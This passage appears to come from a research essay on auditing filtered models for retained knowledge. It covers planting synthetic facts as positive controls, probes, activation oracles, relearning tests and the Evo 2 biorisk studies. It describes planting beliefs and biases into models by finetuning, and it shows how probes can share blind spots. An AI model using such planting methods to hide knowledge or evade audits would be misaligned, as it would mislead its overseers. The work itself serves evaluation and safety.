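The easiest remedy is to mix unrelated text into the planting documents. When Minder and colleagues added 4,000 web documents to 40,000 synthetic ones, the trace became much weaker. With 40,000 of each, their agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. The auditor already plans to mix in chemistry papers. But mixing also weakened the models' belief in the planted facts, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B, so she has to repeat the behavioural check.

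Mixing doesn't always make planted knowledge harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues compared mixed and unmixed training in eight cases at matched strength. Activation oracles did clearly worse after mixing in two cases, clearly better in two, and about the same in four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason, because it changed their models' reasoning style and their unmixed models had almost no readable trace to remove.

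They recommend moving the finetuned weights part of the way back towards the original. For a low-rank update, this means multiplying the correction by a number q between 0 and 1:

W′ = W + q(α/r)BA.

In one medical model, the planted bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too weak at 0.6 and below. The model also regained medical knowledge as q fell. The auditor could try several values of q without more training, but it isn't clear that this would make planted facts as hard to find as natural ones.

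Planting during the original training is more promising because it removes the difference in timing. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours to be harder to detect the earlier they are introduced in training, but they tested only a late stage. Even with early planting, the planted documents are still far more explicit than the remarks in a chemistry corpus.

The auditor could vary how directly the documents express each fact. The most direct documents would say that Tomas is afraid of dogs. Less direct ones would describe him crossing the street when he sees a terrier. In the least direct, a paper's methods section would mention that a colleague collected the samples from the farm with the sheepdog, as a colleague had on Tomas's previous two visits. The auditor would assign facts to levels at random and adjust the number of documents until the host used the facts about equally well at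 each level.

If her probe then found 90% of the direct facts, 60% of the implied ones and 25% of those in methods sections, she should expect it to miss most of what the original model learned from scattered remarks. If the rate were similar for all three, the transfer assumption would be more plausible. However, the model may not learn the least direct facts during planting, and a language model asked to write subtle hints may make them all alike.

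### An unfiltered twin

The auditor could also test her probe on a second model, trained in the same way as the chemistry model but with text about people left in. This model would learn about fear, belief and disagreement through ordinary training. If it answers the flask stories correctly but her probe can't find Anna's belief in it, the probe's failure on the chemistry model is very weak evidence that the chemistry model lacks that knowledge.

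Developers who filter their training data may already have such a twin. *Deep Ignorance* trained an unfiltered baseline alongside its filtered models to measure how much knowledge the filtering had removed. To check whether the filtered model did worse only because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, it also trained both kinds of model on the test format, after removing documents that might teach biology. The filtered model still did significantly worse.

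The auditor needs a similar check, because her twin will have been trained on many more stories than the chemistry model. She could train both on short stories in which machines move flasks and nobody is watching. If her probe still finds belief only in the twin, the chemistry model's unfamiliarity with stories is a less likely explanation for the difference.

But a twin is a very strong positive. It may have been trained on billions of words about people, while the chemistry model was trained on only passing remarks, so the comparison again suffers from spectrum bias. She could train a series of smaller models with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the text about people left in, and find the level at which her probe stops working. That would be its detection limit for natural text, although these models would still learn about people from ordinary stories and conversations rather than from remarks in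 chemistry papers.

The twin also has the natural facts about people that she needs to test commutability. She could plant facts about invented people in a copy of the twin and compare them with facts the twin had already learned about real people, matching the two sets for how well the model uses them. If her probe found 80% of the planted facts and only 50% of the natural ones, she should expect at least some drop from planted to natural facts in the chemistry model too. The drop might be larger there, because the twin has a well-developed concept of people to connect its natural facts to and the chemistry model may not.

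## From a detection rate to a claim of absence

Suppose the auditor's probe finds 90% of the items she planted and correctly reports nothing in 95% of the cases without one. She runs it on the original chemistry model, and it reports nothing. The chance that the model has the knowledge anyway also depends on how likely she thought this was before she looked. If that prior probability is π, the sensitivity is S and the specificity is C, Bayes' theorem gives

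P(present | nothing found) = π(1 − S) / [π(1 − S) + (1 − π)C].

With a prior of 0.5, the probability that the model has the knowledge despite a negative probe result is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%. If the probe finds only half of unplanted knowledge, the probability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.475), or about 34%. The researcher can't tell from her planted items alone which figure applies.

| Prior | After a null, S = 0.9 | After a null, S = 0.5 | After a null, S = 0.1 |
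|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 34% | 49% |
| 90% | 49% | 83% | 90% |

When a probe with a sensitivity of 0.1 finds nothing, the result hardly changes a researcher's mind. If she starts out 90% confident that the model has the knowledge, perhaps because chemistry papers are full of disputes between chemists, she should still be at about even odds after a very good probe finds nothing.

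Specificity matters much less than sensitivity here. With a prior of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.9, lowering the specificity from 0.95 to 0.80 raises the chance that the model has the knowledge despite a null result from only 10% to 11%. An auditor who expects a null result should therefore spend most of her effort on sensitivity.

If she is unsure about the probe's sensitivity, she should average the miss rates. Suppose she thinks the probe is equally likely to find 90% or 50% of unplanted knowledge. The average miss rate is then 30%, and the chance that the knowledge is present is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.95), or 24%.

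The sensitivity on planted items is also only an estimate. If the probe finds all 40 planted items, setting S = 1 in the formula implies that the model certainly lacks the knowledge, which is too strong a conclusion. A probe with a true miss rate of m finds all 40 with probability (1 − m)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 7.2%. So she can't rule out a miss rate of about 7%, and at that rate a prior of 0.5 leaves a 7% chance that the model has the knowledge. If the probe finds 36 of the 40, the miss rate could be as high as 21%, which would raise the chance to 18%.

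To lower the upper limit on the miss rate to 1%, she would need to test about 300 planted items without a miss. But that would reduce the uncertainty only about planted items.

### Estimating what a search missed

Software engineers have a similar problem when they want to know how many bugs remain in a program. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed error seeding, in which a team plants known bugs and counts how many of them the testers find. If the testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 20 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real bugs too. That suggests 25 real bugs in total, with five still to find. In general,

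real bugs ≈ real bugs found × (bugs planted / planted bugs found).

This estimate also relies on the transfer assumption, so it is too low if planted bugs are easier to find than real ones. A programmer can easily plant a wrong sign, but it is harder to plant the kind of bug that comes from misunderstanding what the program is for.

Astronomers do something similar in injection-recovery tests. NASA's Kepler telescope detected planets by the slight dip in a star's brightness when a planet crosses in front of it. Astronomers added artificial dips to the data and measured what share their detection software recovered for each planet size and orbital period. They could then correct their count of real planets for those the software had missed. To count false alarms, which is also the purpose of the auditor's sham copy, they ran the software on data turned upside down, in which a real dip becomes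 a bump.

Artificial dips can't reveal every kind of miss, because most planets never cross in front of their star as seen from Earth. For a planet like ours around a star like the Sun, the chance that the orbit lines up is about 1 in 200. Astronomers can calculate that chance from geometry and correct for it. The chemistry model may likewise store some knowledge in a form that the auditor's probe can never read, but she has no similar way to calculate how much.

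Both methods scale up a number of real finds, and the auditor has none. Zero divided by any sensitivity is zero, so she would get the same estimate from an excellent probe and a terrible one. She needs an upper limit instead. Suppose the model contains N unplanted items and the probe finds each one independently with probability S. It misses all of them with probability

(1 − S)ᴺ.

At 95% confidence, she can rule out any N for which this is below 5%. The largest N she can't rule out is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − S), rounded down.

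| Sensitivity | Formula gives | Most items the model could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 28.4 | 28 |

The limit applies only to items of the kind and strength for which she measured S. If the probe finds 90% of facts planted with 10,000 documents, the model probably has at most one fact that strong among those she searched for, but it could have hundreds of weaker ones.

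A wider search also needs a stricter threshold. If she checks 500 chemists named in the training papers and wants a 95% chance of no false alarms, she needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 per chemist. To set that threshold she needs tens of thousands of withheld people, which is easy because she only has to invent their names. She also has to measure the sensitivity again at the new threshold, because if it falls from 0.9 to 0.5, her limit rises from one fact to four.

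### When one cause hides everything

Multiplying the miss probabilities is correct only if the misses are independent, and they probably aren't. Any information the chemistry model has about people came from the same papers in the same training run. If it stores one chemist's rivalries in a form the probe can't detect, it probably stores other chemists' rivalries that way too.

Suppose there is an even chance that the model uses a form in which the probe finds 90% of items and an even chance that it uses one in which the probe finds 10%. The average sensitivity is 50%. If the misses were independent, the probe would miss four items out of four about 6% of the time. The real figure is

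0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.33,

or 33%. A complete blind spot is worse. If there is a 5% chance that the probe can't read anything the model knows about people, the chance of missing everything never falls below 5%, however many items there are. At 95% confidence, the auditor then has no upper limit at all.

The experimenter can also create a shared blind spot. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models on web text from which a classifier had removed medical documents. The same classifier selected the held-out medical documents for some of their tests, and they warn that the filter and those tests may share blind spots. If the classifier overlooked a branch of medicine, the model could learn it and those tests would miss it. They therefore also used research papers and exam questions from other sources. The auditor runs a similar risk if the same language model writes both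 her planted documents and the stories that train her probe.

Adding a second tool helps only if it finds items the first one misses, and planted items can be used to check this. Suppose a probe and an activation oracle each miss 10 of 40 planted items. If their misses were independent, both would miss about two or three items, and together they would find about 94%. If both miss nine items, together they find only 78%, barely more than the 75% that either finds alone.

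### Excluded viruses in a genome model

Evo 2 is trained on DNA sequences much as a language model is trained on text. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether the model had learned about these viruses anyway. They trained a linear probe on Evo 2's activations for 37 influenza strains to predict how severe each strain was in mice, then tested the probe on 332 other strains. At the best layer, its predictions correlated at 0.46 with the laboratory measurements. They conclude that the model probably acquired knowledge of these viruses despite the filtering.

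This probe might have learned to predict severity from general features of the sequences, even if the model had learned nothing about these viruses. Hewitt and Liang raise the same concern about successful probes.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model. Evo 2's best correlation was 77% higher than Llama's, which was about 0.26. So a model that wasn't trained on genomes reached more than half of Evo 2's correlation. Evo 2 may do better because it has some knowledge of influenza, or just because it represents any DNA sequence in a more useful way.

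Ivan and Kwoh (2019) compiled the severity measurements for *Rule-based meta-analysis reveals the major role of PB2*. Simple rules they learned from the viruses' protein sequences, without a pretrained model, classified severity correctly 65% to 84% of the time on average, depending on the dataset. Severity also varied by subtype. In the mouse breed that Wei and colleagues used, 43% of records for one common subtype were in the most severe class, compared with 28% for another. A probe that recognised only the subtype would therefore have some success in predicting severity.

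The choice of test strains matters too. Wei and colleagues divided their strains partly at random, which can put close relatives in both the training and test sets. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that random splits can inflate scores. They used stricter splits to test 66 genome models on classifying viruses. One model scored 56.5 out of 100 at predicting hosts when the test viruses came from genera absent from the training set, but only 5.5 when they were more recent than the training viruses.

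On 10 of Ye and colleagues' 12 tasks, a simple network trained directly on labelled sequences beat a classifier that used features from the largest Evo 2 model. Classifying viruses well therefore doesn't require a model with prior knowledge of them. But a model can also acquire knowledge that was meant to be excluded. One trained without any viral sequences did well on several tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned from remnants of viruses in the genomes of their hosts, somewhat as a model trained on chemistry papers might learn about people from remarks in them.

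Finetuning gave another ambiguous result. Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 on about 94,000 influenza sequences. Within 100 steps the model became much better at predicting such sequences, but the probe's best correlation rose by only 5%. They argue that the relevant knowledge was already in the model. The probe may instead rely on features that have little to do with the model's knowledge of these viruses. The new sequences also came without severity measurements, so they may not have taught the model anything about severity.

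### Controls that would settle it

The easiest missing control to add is a copy of Evo 2 with random weights. *Genomic Foundationless Models* compared seven genome models with untrained versions on 52 tasks, and the untrained versions did surprisingly well. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found similar results in models of brain recordings. For three of six models, probes on an untrained copy classified sleep stages at least as well as probes on the trained one. Scores from two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.03 on average and by up to 0.115, so an experimenter needs several untrained copies.

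If a probe scored 0.45 on untrained copies of Evo 2, the 0.46 would be no evidence of retained knowledge. If it scored 0.1, training on DNA must have helped, but the improvement might have come from genomes the developers meant to include.

Planted knowledge could show how much a probe learns from its 37 labels. An experimenter could invent thousands of harmless sequences in which a pattern near the start determines a marker near the end, then finetune one copy of Evo 2, the host, on them. She would finetune a second copy, the sham, on the same sequences with the markers shuffled, which removes the link. She would then give both copies only the first halves of new sequences and, for each copy, train a probe on 37 of them to predict the marker. If the correlation is 0.45 in the host and 0.40 in the sham, the probe gets most of its success from the labels. If the sham's correlation is only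 0.10, the probe relies mostly on what the host learned, and the 0.46 on real viruses would be better evidence of knowledge in Evo 2.

Even then, she would want to compare Evo 2 with a version trained without the filtering, to see how much the excluded viruses would have added. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* made this comparison with probes that predict which parts of a folded protein touch. Removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the probes' precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model. The probes still worked on the filtered model, but without the unfiltered model nobody could have told how much viral data would have improved them.

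Bacterial traits can serve as a positive control because Evo 2's developers didn't exclude bacteria from the training data. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) reports that simple probes can detect antibiotic resistance from the model's activations. An experimenter could measure how much better probes perform on Evo 2 than on an untrained copy, then compare that difference for bacterial traits and for the excluded viruses.

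A probe can also succeed because a subject is unfamiliar to the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while filtering out medical text, in some cases word by word. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Yet a linear probe on the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical words almost as well as on an unfiltered model. It struggled to tell words in neurology papers from words in infectious disease papers. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models distinguish text like their training data from text unlike it.

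If the auditor's probe can tell sentences about people from sentences about compounds, she should therefore not count that as knowledge of people. A model that had never read about people might easily make that distinction. A better test is whether the probe can tell stories in which Anna is right about the flask from stories in which she is wrong, because both kinds are equally unlike a chemistry model's training data.

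### Measuring how fast a model relearns

In a relearning test, the experimenter instead finetunes the filtered model on the withheld subject and measures how much training it needs to match an unfiltered model. A model that already knows part of the subject should need less. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory this way in the 1880s. He found that he could relearn lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he no longer remembered them.

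Rathi and Radford compared filtering training data with a method that scrambles a trained model's representations of medicine. At first, the scrambled model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. But a model trained with the medical words removed needed 13 times as much finetuning as the scrambled model to catch up with an unfiltered one. An auditor who looked only at the starting scores would have thought the scrambled model knew less.

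The amount of training needed varied enormously between studies.

| Study | Withheld subject | Largest model | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Proxy for biological-weapons knowledge | 6.9 billion parameters | Substantial resistance up to 305 million tokens |
| Filtered protein models | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Caught up within 1.4 billion tokens |
| *DETER*, filtering only | Medicine | 1 billion | Caught up after 0.10 million tokens |
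| *DETER*, filtering and suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | Caught up after 2.09 million tokens |

These figures can't be used to rank the filters, because the studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* used test questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted the text of medical papers. A model might get better at that partly by learning the papers' style. The protein study estimated that recovery cost less than $80 even for its largest model, so relearning can be cheap even when it takes many tokens.

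Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model started with less knowledge. In the last row of the table, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps to train the model against predicting medical documents. That model had processed more medical text than the filtered one but needed 20 times as much finetuning to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi leave to future work the question of how much medical knowledge the model retains. An auditor can fairly compare a model with a filtered one only if nobody has trained either model against the subject.

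Fast relearning can also mislead, because the finetuning data itself teaches the subject being tested. *Deep Ignorance* gets around this by finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text instead. This quickly undid the effect of a method that suppresses knowledge after training, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the withheld biology. The Wikipedia text presumably taught little about that subject, so the suppressed model must already have had the knowledge.

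The result was less clear in the protein models. Finetuning a filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins raised its correlation with viral protein measurements from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same finetuning and stayed 0.091 ahead. Much of the gain probably came from better prediction of mutation effects in general, so an experimenter has to give both models the same finetuning.

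A model's test score can also improve when it has learned nothing true. *Deep Ignorance* reports that adding documents full of false biology to the training data often raised the filtered models' scores. The paper suggests that the documents made the models better at using shortcuts in the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option multiple-choice test. An auditor who runs a relearning test should therefore also run a sham version, with false or shuffled facts, and subtract its improvement from the real test's.

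For the chemistry model, she could count how many flask stories it needs before it reliably predicts where Anna will look. Suppose it needs 20,000, while copies trained on data from which she had also filtered remarks about people need 25,000 on average. If the difference is larger than the variation between copies, it suggests that the model learned something from the remarks. She can also calibrate this test with planted knowledge. If a host that learned psychological regularities from 1,000 documents relearns no faster than the sham copy, the test can't detect knowledge that weak.

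Relearning doesn't require her to know which layer holds the knowledge or whether a linear classifier can read it, so it can reveal knowledge that her probe misses. It works poorly for a single fact, since one document about Tomas Verrin's fear of dogs would teach the model that he fears dogs even if it hadn't known this before. She could avoid this by finetuning on half of the planted people and testing on the other half, whose facts never appear in the finetuning data. For the original chemistry model, she would have to guess which real people to ask about.

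A probe can sometimes detect information that barely shows in the model's outputs. In a second test by Wei and colleagues, Evo 2's own probabilities for mutated viral sequences had a correlation of only 0.034 with the mutations' measured effects. Raising this to 0.164 took 2,000 steps of finetuning, but a probe on the original model reached 0.159 on a similar set. The probe learned from 5,600 labelled mutations, so its score isn't purely a measure of the model's existing knowledge. A probe can also show whether a concept is active during a particular task, which relearning can't do.

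Neither test shows much about what the model can do with information in its prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about the withheld biology when given a passage containing the answer. Likewise, a chemistry model with no knowledge of people might be able to answer questions about them if its prompt included a page on the subject.

### Wording the claim

No probe can show that the chemistry model has no knowledge of people. After a null result, a developer can defend a narrower claim that specifies the kind of knowledge, the doses tested, the detection limit, the host and the transfer assumption. With invented numbers, such a claim might read as follows.

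> Linear probes found no fears or rivalries for any of 500 chemists named in the training papers of model X. At the threshold used, a search of this size produces a false alarm 5% of the time. The probes were tested at the same threshold on a copy of model X finetuned on facts of this kind, with 100 to 30,000 synthetic documents per fact. The detection limit, at which they found 80% of the facts, was 10,000 documents. If the model's own facts are as easy to detect as planted ones, and the probes miss each one independently, then at 95% confidence the model holds at most one fact about these chemists as strong as those planted with 10,000 documents. The first assumption is doubtful because, in an unfiltered twin, the probes found 80% of planted facts but only 50% of natural facts that the twin used equally well. At a 50% detection rate, the model could hold up to four such facts. The result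 does not cover weaker facts, other people, the ability to reason about false beliefs, or information in the prompt.

The auditor can claim even less about Anna and the flask if she never managed to teach a host to track false beliefs. She can then report only that her probe scored 50% on the stories and that she doesn't know how often it would find the concept in a chemistry model that had it.
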